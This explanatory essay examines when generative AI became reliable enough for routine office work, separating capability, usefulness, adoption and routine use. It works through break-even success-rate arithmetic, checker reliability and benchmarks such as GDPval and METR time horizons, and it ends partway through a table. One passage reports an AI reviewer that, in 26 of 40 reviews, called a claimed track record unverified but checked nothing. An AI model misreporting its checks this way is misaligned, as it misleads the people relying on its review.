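# When generative AI became reliable enough for routine professional work, and how to date its adoption by firms

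## What is being dated: capability, usefulness, adoption and routine use

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or other content on request. Most of the versions that offices use rest on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, one token at a time (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). A chatbot lets people converse with such a model. An agent uses the same sort of model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as files, a web browser or a code editor. Developers can also send requests to a model from their own programs through an application programming interface (API), and the seller normally charges for this by the token. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, so generating a 400-word letter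 cost about four cents.

Generative AI products went from a curiosity to ordinary office tools sometime after late 2022, but estimates of when differ by years. This is partly because the data are thin, but a good deal of the disagreement comes from people dating different things under one name. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, complains that researchers describe firms as adopting AI, using it, investing in it or implementing it more or less interchangeably, and rarely state which of these their data record.

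### The tools and their dates

Most of the important dates come from the sellers' launch notices: GitHub (2022) for code completion, OpenAI (2022) for ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023) and Microsoft (2023) for the first versions aimed at large companies, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) for an agent that does general office work. Two posts on programmer Simon Willison's blog, one of them a *Live blog* from 2025, give the exact launch days of ChatGPT and Anthropic's coding agent.

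| Date | Product | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June 2022 | GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types | Any developer, $10 a month |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, a general chatbot | Anyone, free |
| 28 August 2023 | ChatGPT Enterprise | Organisations with at least 150 users |
| 1 November 2023 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, inside Word, Excel and Outlook | Enterprises buying at least 300 seats, $30 per user a month |
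| January 2024 | ChatGPT Team; Microsoft 365 Copilot with no seat minimum | Small firms, $25 to $30 per user a month |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Code, a coding agent, on general release | Developers |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Individual and Team subscribers; Enterprise plans from 8 August |

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible-sounding answers that were wrong. It could also claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the question was rephrased. This sensitivity to phrasing is a failure of reliability, which means how consistently and predictably a system succeeds and how limited its failures are. A system can have a respectable success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated standard, and still be unreliable.

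For small firms, the date that matters is probably January 2024. OpenAI had promised not to train models on ChatGPT Enterprise customers' data, but the law firm Proskauer noted that many small businesses likely couldn't get those terms, because they needed either 150 users or the technical work of using the API. Proskauer thought some might manage with individual accounts and an internal policy about what not to type in. On 11 January, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Team to Target SMBs* (Devlin, 2024) reported a new plan for teams of 150 or fewer, and on 15 January Microsoft (2024) dropped its seat minimum.

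The AI agents of 2025 could carry out tasks as well as converse. ChatGPT agent had its own virtual computer with a browser and a terminal, and could research three competitors and build a slide deck about them on request. OpenAI has since marked the launch post as outdated. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's business customers, reports that the enterprise subscription increasingly includes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so that by late 2026 large firms tend to buy chat and agents together. Up to March 2026, however, chat and similar features still generated the vast majority of the text.

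### Four events under one name

Saying that generative AI "became a work tool" can mean that a model can do a task to a professional standard (capability), that using it saves time or money even after someone checks the result (usefulness), that a firm uses it somewhere (adoption), or that workers use it daily or weekly as a normal part of the job (routine use). These four can happen at very different times.

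Even a task as narrow as drafting client letters has no single capability date. Suppose an accountant at a ten-person firm asked ChatGPT in December 2022 for a polite reminder about missing receipts. She would have got a letter she could send, so capability for that kind of letter dates from ChatGPT's first weeks. For a letter explaining how a tax rule applies to the sale of a client's building, a fair-minded tester might put the date two or three years later, because ChatGPT could give fluent wrong answers, as OpenAI warned.

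The threshold is also open to interpretation. OpenAI announced in July 2025 that, on its benchmark of knowledge-work tasks, experts judged ChatGPT agent's output comparable to or better than that of skilled humans in roughly half of cases. This result supports both the view that the tool had arrived and the objection that it still fell short about half the time.

Usefulness depends mainly on how much staff time the tool saves. If a letter takes 20 minutes by hand, but 2 minutes to prompt and 8 to check with the tool, the firm saves ten minutes, worth $10 when staff time is worth $60 an hour. Ten seats of ChatGPT Team cost $300 a month at OpenAI's monthly-billing price of $30 a seat, so the firm needs thirty such letters a month to cover the subscription, and more if some drafts are unusable. If a tax letter takes 18 minutes to check against the client's file, the tool saves no time, however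 well the draft is written. Confidentiality can also delay usefulness. Firms whose partners won't let anyone paste client details into a personal account could get little use from the tool before January 2024, so their earliest date for usefulness is about a year after capability.

The partners dither and buy their seats in June 2024. Anyone working from payment records would date adoption there, but other definitions give other answers:

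- OpenAI wrote in August 2023 that teams in over 80% of Fortune 500 companies had adopted ChatGPT, and a footnote explains that it had counted companies with accounts registered to corporate email domains. By that rule the accounting firm adopted in December 2022, if the accountant signed up with her work address.
- The US Census Bureau's two-weekly survey of businesses, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), asked until late 2025 whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A partner who thinks of letters as office administration might well answer no. In November 2025, as Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, describes, the Bureau changed the wording to cover any business function, and the same partner now answers yes. Nothing in the office has changed. Statisticians call this a break in series: the figures before and after a change of question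 do not compare.

Routine use begins in, say, autumn 2025, when most of the firm's ten people draft letters with the tool every week. That is nearly three years after the tool first produced a letter fit to send. Someone writing a history of AI in accounting could defend December 2022, January 2024, June 2024 or autumn 2025 as the date AI arrived at this firm.

Capability, usefulness, adoption and routine use do not necessarily lead from one to the next, so a good date for one may not provide even approximate dates for the others.

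They need not come in that order. A junior at the accounting firm may have used a personal account every week since March 2023 without telling anyone, so his routine use would have come before the firm adopted anything. Allen cites early workplace surveys that found a good deal of use without management's knowledge or approval. A firm can also buy a tool before it knows whether the tool is useful.

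Even when a model is capable of a task, obstacles that have little to do with the model can stand in the way of its usefulness, adoption and routine use. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effect on jobs, includes among them costs, complementary investments, data, governance rules, managers' beliefs, workers' acceptance of the tool, and whether its output meets the quality that the next step in the work requires. Everett Rogers, whose theory of how innovations spread is still the usual starting point, divided adoption into knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. According to the summary of his work in *The Deployment Wall* (2026), most failures come in the last two stages, after the firm has decided to go ahead. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "AI use", which means that a firm applies AI in at least one function, and "AI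 integration", which means that AI is embedded in recurring processes.

### Counting adopters

Adoption is a yes-or-no measure, while intensity is how much an adopter uses the tool, in hours, messages, tokens or money. Chatterji and colleagues found that the text ChatGPT Enterprise customers generated grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had already adopted by June 2025. A chart of adopters would not show that fourfold growth, because those firms were already counted at the start. Such a chart can also include firms that are not using the tool, because under their definition a firm adopts when it opens a paid workspace and stays in the data even in weeks when nobody there uses it.

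Adoption rates also depend on whether one counts firms or workers. A firm-weighted rate is the share of firms that have adopted, so a firm of three people counts as much as one of 40,000. An employment-weighted rate is the share of workers whose employers have adopted, whether or not those workers use the tool themselves. In the US figures that Allen gives, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and 56.2% of employment. If only those firms adopted AI, and all of them did, the firm-weighted rate would be 0.9% and the employment-weighted rate 56.2%.

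For the end of 2025, Allen reports a firm-weighted adoption rate of about 18% from the BTOS and an employment-weighted rate of about 78% from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives. Weighting probably explains much of the difference, but the executives were also answering a broader question, which covered seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. For text generation with large language models alone, the rate in the executive survey was 54%.

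Figures for "AI" use can also mislead, because the term is much older and broader than generative AI. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* reprints the definitions that survey designers have used. The Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey counted speech recognition, machine vision and machine learning, with sales forecasting as one of its examples. A retailer that forecast sales with machine learning therefore counted as an AI user three years before ChatGPT was released. Other researchers ask specifically about tools that create text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and name ChatGPT.

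Castellacci separates analytical, perceptual and generative AI, and the accounting firm could easily have all three: software that flags odd ledger entries, an app that reads scanned receipts, and the chatbot that drafts letters. He argues that researchers should count applications, each a technology used for a purpose in a particular business function, instead of asking whether a whole firm has adopted AI. This seems to me the right way to date adoption in principle, but it is hard in practice because few surveys collect the information. Goldschlag also points out that AI is often built into specialised software without the user knowing, which lowers reported use.

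Researchers usually plot adoption as a curve over time. For many past technologies the curve is S-shaped, because adoption starts with a few users, rises steeply as others copy them, then slowly levels off towards a ceiling. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) describes AI as following this path unusually quickly, reaching in two years adoption rates that took the internet around five, with early use concentrated in a few regions and tasks.

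The steepest point of such a curve, halfway to its ceiling, is a natural date for adoption, but the ceiling is unknown while the curve is still rising. The halfway mark is 20% of firms if adoption will stop at 40%, but 45% if it will stop at 90%, and adoption may take years longer to reach that level. Dating the adoption of generative AI is also harder because the products keep changing. A firm that adopted code completion in 2022 and one that adopted agents in 2025 are on the same curve, though they bought rather different products.

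### Which evidence bears on which event

Tests in which models do professional tasks and experts grade the results provide evidence about capability. They give a clear date, the model's release, but only for a simplified version of the task, and they do not show whether anyone uses the model. Workplace experiments, in which some staff get the tool and others do not, provide evidence about usefulness, because researchers can time the whole job, including the checking. They can show only that a tool was useful by a certain date, because researchers test whichever model is available, and an earlier one might have been good enough.

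The main sources on adoption are surveys of firms and payment records. Payment records can date a first purchase to the day but miss free and personal accounts. Surveys capture unpaid use if the respondent knows about it. In late 2025, about one in ten BTOS respondents answered "do not know" to the AI question.

Establishing routine use requires evidence of how often workers use the tool, either from surveys of workers or from sellers' usage logs. Workers can misremember. Logs avoid that problem but cover only one seller's customers, and Chatterji and colleagues caution that a company they class as a non-adopter may be using a competitor's product.

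## When a tool that sometimes fails is worth using

The accounting firm saved time on reminder letters but not on tax letters, which took too long to check. Neither calculation included the mistakes that a checker misses and sends out. Including them gives the success rate a tool needs before it is worth using on a particular task.

### The break-even success rate

Let H be the minutes a task takes by hand, c the minutes someone spends prompting the tool and checking its result, and p the success rate. Every attempt costs c, whether or not it works. If it works, there is nothing more to pay. If it fails, the checker notices in a share d of cases, and someone then does the task by hand for another H minutes. In the remaining cases the failure slips through and costs L, also in minutes: the time it takes to trace the error later, correct it and placate whoever received it. An average failure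 therefore costs dH + (1 − d)L, and an average task done with the tool costs

c + (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)L]

The tool pays if this is less than H. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

p > 1 − (H − c) / [dH + (1 − d)L]

H − c is the time the firm saves on an attempt if nothing goes wrong, and the expression in square brackets is the time it loses to a failure. If the first is 40 minutes and the second is 400, the tool saves time on average as long as it fails less than one time in ten.

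When the checker catches every failure, L drops out and the break-even success rate is c/H, the time spent prompting and checking divided by the time the task takes by hand. For the reminder letters, that is 10 minutes out of 20, or 50%. The table gives a worked example for a task that takes an hour by hand.

| Minutes to prompt and check | Failures caught | Cost of a missed failure | Success rate needed |
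|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | All | None missed | 33% |
| 50 | All | None missed | 83% |
| 20 | 90% | 600 minutes (10 hours) | 65% |
| 20 | 90% | 6,000 minutes (100 hours) | 94% |
| 20 | 90% | 30,000 minutes (500 hours) | About 99% |

A model that succeeds 70% of the time can be worth using if a missed failure takes ten hours to fix, but not if it takes a hundred. The reliability needed varies by task, so a single model release can make the tool useful for some of an office's work years before it is useful for the rest.

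METR, an organisation that tests AI models, makes the same point about its best-known measure, which rates models by the length of task they complete half the time. It warns in a note that a model's score doesn't show which tasks people can hand over, because some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, namely those where reliability is critical and the result is hard to check. In the table's terms, 98% is the break-even point when a missed failure wastes about 320 hours.

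The thresholds are too strict in one respect, because they assume that people working by hand never make mistakes. Suppose they make an unnoticed error one time in a hundred, and that each such error loses 6,000 minutes, whether a person or the tool makes it. The average task by hand then takes 120 minutes instead of 60, including time lost to errors, and the success rate the tool needs falls from 94% to 86%.

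Most firms also want to do better than break even before they change how they work. In One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, uses a version of the formula with only H, c and p. For an hour-long task whose result takes half an hour to check, he advises handing it to AI only if success is very likely, although the break-even success rate is not much above 50%. For a seven-hour task, he estimates that a 72% success rate saves about three hours, which is what the formula gives if prompting and checking take two hours.

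### Cheaper checking

A firm can make a tool worth using sooner without a better model. If prompting and checking take 50 minutes on an hour-long task, using a model with a 70% success rate loses time. If the firm cuts the prompting and checking to 20 minutes, say by having the tool link each figure to its source, the same model is well worth using. Catching more failures also helps. If each missed failure loses the firm 6,000 minutes, catching 99% of failures instead of 90% lowers the success rate needed from 94% to about 66%.

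This helps explain why tools became useful in some kinds of work well before others. *The Novelty Bottleneck (2026)* sorts tasks by how much of the work is new and how far software can check the result. Fixing a routine bug in a program with automated tests takes little human effort. A standard report may be just as routine, but a person still has to read it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* similarly argues that chatbots and image generators caught on early because people could judge the results with almost no effort. It predicts that as agents take on longer and more complex work, the cost of doing a task will fall faster than the cost of verifying it.

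AI can do some of the checking too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested leading models and two commercial review tools on ten psychology papers in which Litvak had planted 100 errors. The best single system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. He didn't measure false alarms, which also take time to check.

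Pooling works less well if models make the same mistakes. *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, from the data company Toloka, reports a test of agents on tasks governed by company policies. When two models from different laboratories both failed a task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. So even if a second model is useful for reading a psychology paper, it may be a poor check on an agent that has misread the expenses policy.

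How strictly a firm sets an automatic checker can greatly affect how many wrong answers get through. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows (2026)*, a verifier scored AI answers to difficult questions, and the system released those above a threshold and sent the rest to human experts. With the threshold at 0.90, the system released about 32% of answers, and 13% of those were wrong. Letting the AI revise its rejected answers once raised the share released to 63%, of which 14% were wrong. The error rate fell to about 1.5% only when the system required a perfect score and allowed up to ten rounds.

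Even that wasn't enough to get the strict setting approved. No setting passed a further test of whether a firm could establish with confidence that errors stayed below 5%, in any of 30 repetitions, even with 800 expert evaluations. High thresholds take many tests to confirm. If a firm checks a run of results and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly three divided by the number checked. It would therefore need about 50 results in a row without a failure to confirm the 94% threshold in the table, and about 230 for the one near 99%. METR has the same difficulty in its own tests, and estimates that measuring performance at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. A model might therefore reach the threshold for a high-stakes task months before anyone could show that it had.

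### Trying the model first

OpenAI researchers have applied nearly the same arithmetic to real professional work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts compare the models' results with human ones. Their cost model assumes that an expert tries the AI, reviews the result and does the job by hand if it isn't good enough. On the 220 tasks they used for this, doing the work by hand took an average of 404 minutes, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109.

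Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the reviewer catches every failure, so the break-even success rate is about 28%, which is the review time plus the model's few minutes of work, divided by the 404 minutes the expert takes unaided. They count an attempt as a success if graders preferred it to the human expert's work. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, and using it would have slowed the expert to 0.87 times the unaided speed. The smaller reasoning model o4-mini succeeded 29.1% of the time, which gives a speed of 1.02 times, and GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time, which gives 1.12 times. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o4-mini in April 2025, so by this measure the average task in the set became barely worth delegating sometime between those dates.

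If the expert keeps asking for new drafts instead of giving up after one, the gain with GPT-5 rises to 1.39 times. With GPT-4o, doing this more than doubles the time the task takes, because the expert would review eight drafts on average to get one worth keeping.

Beating an experienced professional is a high standard for a draft, though, and a lower one would give an earlier date. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated only about 29% of its attempts bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest were usable or better than the human's. If an expert had accepted every attempt not rated bad or catastrophic, GPT-5's success rate would have been about 82% and the work would have gone roughly 2.2 times as fast.

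Given this uncertainty, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) estimates a range for the speed-up from GPT-5, from 1.12 times if failed drafts must be completely redone to 3.56 times if they need no repair. Even a model that produced perfect drafts could not exceed 3.56 times if it took as long as GPT-5 to produce them, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each one. OpenAI's announcement had said that models could do these tasks "roughly 100x faster", but that figure counts only the model's working time.

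Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out two things that reduce the gain. Their formula has no term for the time spent writing the prompt, and the benchmark's prompts were detailed. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse. One attempt with GPT-5 saves about 44 minutes per task, so an expert who needed 40 minutes to write a full brief would barely benefit. The researchers acknowledge that the formula also omits the harm from catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, which is at most one task in 55. If reviewers missed a tenth of them, each missed mistake would have to cause a loss equal to about 400 hours of work to cancel the saving. A loss that large is quite possible from a wrong diagnosis but implausible from a clumsy slide deck.

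### What falling prices change

The calculations so far leave out the price of the model. If staff time costs $60 an hour, each dollar spent on the model adds a minute to c.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year over the past five years. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, in January 2025 at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 66% a quarter, and slows to about 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

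A fall in the model's price hardly matters for a chat answer that a professional checks. Judging by the GDPval figures, GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, while the expert's review cost $86. A 13-fold fall in the model's price would save 70 cents out of nearly $87. The accounting firm's letters cost about four cents each to generate and $8 to check, so even a free model would have become worth using at practically the same date.

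Long agent runs cost more because an agent calls the model at every step and usually resends much of its earlier work each time. At Claude Opus 4's 2025 list price, a run that read two million tokens cost $30 for input alone. On an hour-long task with 20 minutes of prompting and checking, that $30 raises the break-even success rate from 33% to 83%, as much as half an hour of extra checking would. A 13-fold fall in price lowers the break-even rate to 37%. Price matters even more when automated tests check the work, because the model then accounts for most of the cost.

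Firms get the full fall in price only if an older model performs well enough for them. *The Price of Progress (2025)* found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, but the price of running the newest and best models rose between three- and eighteenfold. A firm whose task needs a score of 70% can wait for that to get cheap, but one that needs 98% may have to buy the newest model, and paying more doesn't guarantee 98%. In Toloka's test, the most reliable agent cost $4.24 a task, while two less reliable ones cost $5.39 and $7.22.

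### Careless checkers and unknown losses

The weakest assumption in the table is probably that checkers catch 90% of failures. In *EduPanel (2026)*, a study of an AI system that grades teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors planted in its output and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct output. If checkers catch 44% of failures and each one they miss means ten hours of lost time, the break-even success rate is 89% instead of 65%. Redoing the good work that checkers wrongly reject raises it by about another percentage point.

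People also tend to check less carefully when a tool has usually been right. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

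If this happens in offices, p and d are linked, and a better model can leave a firm worse off. Suppose each missed failure loses the firm 6,000 minutes. With a 94% success rate and checkers who catch 90% of failures, the average task takes about 59 minutes, including those losses, just under the hour it takes by hand. If the firm then upgrades to a model that succeeds 97% of the time, and its checkers relax until they catch only 44% of failures, the average rises to about 122 minutes. Nobody would see the increase on a timesheet, because the extra time is lost to errors that surface later.

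Training doesn't seem to stop people from being misled by a tool's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour AI course, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on fictitious cases. Doctors whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got sound advice.

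The researchers Shaw and Nave call the habit of accepting AI answers in place of one's own reasoning "cognitive surrender" (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In their experiment with 450 people, described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback raised the rate at which participants rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%, but most of it still got through. Showing people which advice is likely to be wrong may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked on six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Those who also saw a traffic-light accuracy rating, averaged from three other models, reasoned significantly better.

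These experiments may make checkers look worse than they are. Researchers planted the errors, often at high rates, and a participant who stands to earn 20 cents has little reason to be thorough. Lijo's paper includes a model of how much checking is sensible, in which a worker finds fewer errors with each extra minute of checking. In that model, the worker should check less as the AI improves. This saves time, but the share of faulty work that gets through stays the same until the AI is good enough to use without checking.

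Problems arise when workers think the model is better than it is. In Lijo's worked example, someone who believes the failure rate is a tenth of its true value spends about 12 minutes less on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers checking financial briefs. When he told the reviewer that 3% of drafts had an error, though the true rate was 30%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When he gave it the true rate, it let none through. Adding an instruction to treat the claimed track record as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the track record unverified but checked nothing.

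The other weak point is L, which firms rarely know. One way around this is to solve the formula for the value of L at which the tool breaks even. On the hour-long task, with 20 minutes of prompting and checking, a 90% success rate and 90% of failures caught, the tool is worth using as long as the loss from a missed failure is less than about 58 hours of work. A manager who can't estimate L may still be able to say whether it is above or below 58 hours.

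The person who decides whether to use the tool may also not bear the full loss when it fails. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs only their own effort and their own loss from a failure, and shows that such a worker can rationally delegate too much and check too little, at the institution's expense. Suppose a missed error means ten hours of embarrassment and rework for the junior accountant and a hundred hours for the firm. By the table's figures, he should start using the tool once it succeeds 65% of the time, but the firm should want him to wait until it succeeds 94% of the time. A survey that found him using it every week would be good evidence of routine use but poor evidence that the firm was better off.

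Even a firm that keeps careful records can badly underestimate L, because a few disasters may account for most of it. Suppose that out of every thousand missed errors, 999 lose the firm ten hours each and one loses it 50,000 hours, or $3 million at $60 an hour. The average loss is then about 60 hours, and the tool needs a 90% success rate to be worth using, compared with 65% if every missed error lost ten hours. A firm that has seen a hundred missed errors has about a nine-in-ten chance of not having seen a 50,000-hour one.

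## Tests of AI models on professional tasks

A manager who knows what success rate a task requires also needs to know what rate a tool achieves. Researchers have tried to measure this by giving models the kind of work that professionals do and grading the results. Because every tested model has a release date, a test can in principle date a capability to the day. But tests give very different dates because they use different tasks and standards for success.

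### Comparisons with professionals' own work

Patwardhan and colleagues chose GDPval's tasks to represent the digital part of the US economy. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP, and in each took the mostly computer-based occupations with the largest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each of the 44 occupations, 1,320 in all, based on work they had done. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated procedure for handling reservations, using a list of steps and a set of screenshots. The longest tasks take an expert weeks.

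Experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled results from a model and a human professional for 220 of the tasks. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers ran each model three times per task and had three people grade every result, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time.

In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. By the time Patwardhan and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026, several models had passed 50% and the best won or tied roughly 74%. Dating AI's parity with professionals on these tasks to around the end of 2025 may be slightly early, because these rates count ties in the model's favour. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 50% scores 50%, even though the human wins more often. The public leaderboard, as Epoch AI explains, reports both wins alone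 and wins plus ties, and a model's rate for wins alone reaches 50% later.

Two experts grading the same pair of results agreed on which was better 71% of the time. They judged layout and style as well as accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions, so a firm that cares little about slides might have ranked the models differently.

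The researchers also raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a general prompt telling it to check its work and look at images of its finished files. The prompt eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. GPT-5 could already avoid them, so dating capabilities by tests with plain prompts puts some of them too late.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* runs newer models on GDPval's tasks, with access to a web browser and a command line, and ranks them through blind comparisons of their work. The scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, compared with 1730 for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released two months before Opus 5.5. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 136 points means the newer model's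 work should win about 69% of the time. The ranking includes no human professionals, so it can show how fast models overtake each other but not when they overtook people.

Tests on freelance projects give a much later date for reliable AI than GDPval does. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, a month after Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% on GDPval, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best model was thus still below 50% on freelance projects, although the best model on GDPval, which defines success in nearly the same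 way, had passed 50% by spring 2026.

Which model does better also depends on the test. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 scored about the same on GDPval-AA, but Fable 5.2 did about twice as well on the freelance projects.

### Rising tides and crashing waves

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by 39 percentage points in 13 months. Progress on ordinary text tasks was much slower up to 2025. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected over 60,000 ratings of AI answers on more than 6,000 kinds of task. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

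The MIT FutureTech researchers took their tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They kept the 63% of tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and used GPT-5 to turn each one into a short scenario containing all the necessary information. They gave the scenarios to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would judge them. The researchers didn't tell the raters that AI had written the answers.

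A score of 7 meant that a manager could use the answer without edits, 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 that it was better. Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

Mertens and colleagues contrast two ways AI might improve. In a "crashing wave", models nearly always succeed on tasks below a certain length and nearly always fail on longer ones, and each new model raises that length. Workers whose tasks are just above it see AI go from useless to dependable quickly. In a "rising tide", success rates differ little between short and long tasks and rise gradually for both. The MIT data look like a rising tide. Making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, and newer models improved on short and long tasks by about the same amount.

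If AI improves in waves, it becomes reliable at each kind of task on a fairly sharp date, so an office with many kinds of task has many dates. If it improves like a tide, the date depends on the success rate chosen. On the hour-and-a-half tasks, the best models reached 60% in spring 2024 and 70% in summer 2025. If the odds of success keep growing at the same rate, they will reach 80% in early 2027 and 90% in mid-2029. Two firms with identical work could therefore differ by almost four years on when AI became reliable enough, if one needs a success rate of 70% and the other needs 90%.

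Mertens and colleagues make a similar projection, of 88% to 97% on most text tasks by 2030, and treat it as an upper bound because progress may slow. But the newest model they tested came out in August 2025, so their trend leaves out the models that raised the score on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3%. The upper bound may therefore be too low.

Success rates also varied less between occupations than one might expect, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair (counting only the text tasks in those jobs). The rate was 63.9% for office and administrative tasks, such as the accounting firm's reminder letters, and 55.6% for business and financial tasks, which are closer to its tax letters. This eight-point gap hardly explains why the firm found the tool useful for one kind of letter and not the other, and the time it took to check each letter is a much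 better explanation.

The ratings may also be too high. Raters judged answers by reading them and had no stake in whether the answers were right, so a well-written tax letter with a mistake in it could easily have earned a 7. The researchers did screen the raters heavily, and they discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known evidence for something like a wave comes from METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and defines a task's length as the time people typically take to complete it. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them. Each model then attempts every task several times, and software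 marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the time a task takes a person, the model's predicted success rate is

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

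h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a β of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a lower β it is even smaller. When METR first tested GPT-5 in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong). That implies a β of about 0.8. By the same formula, GPT-5's 98% horizon would be about one minute. METR has too few tasks to measure horizons at success rates that close to 100%, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

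At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate can vary widely from task to task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that knew which tasks were in the successful third could have relied on GPT-5 for some two-hour jobs in August 2025, even though its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes.

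The horizons have grown quickly. The table's figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
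| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
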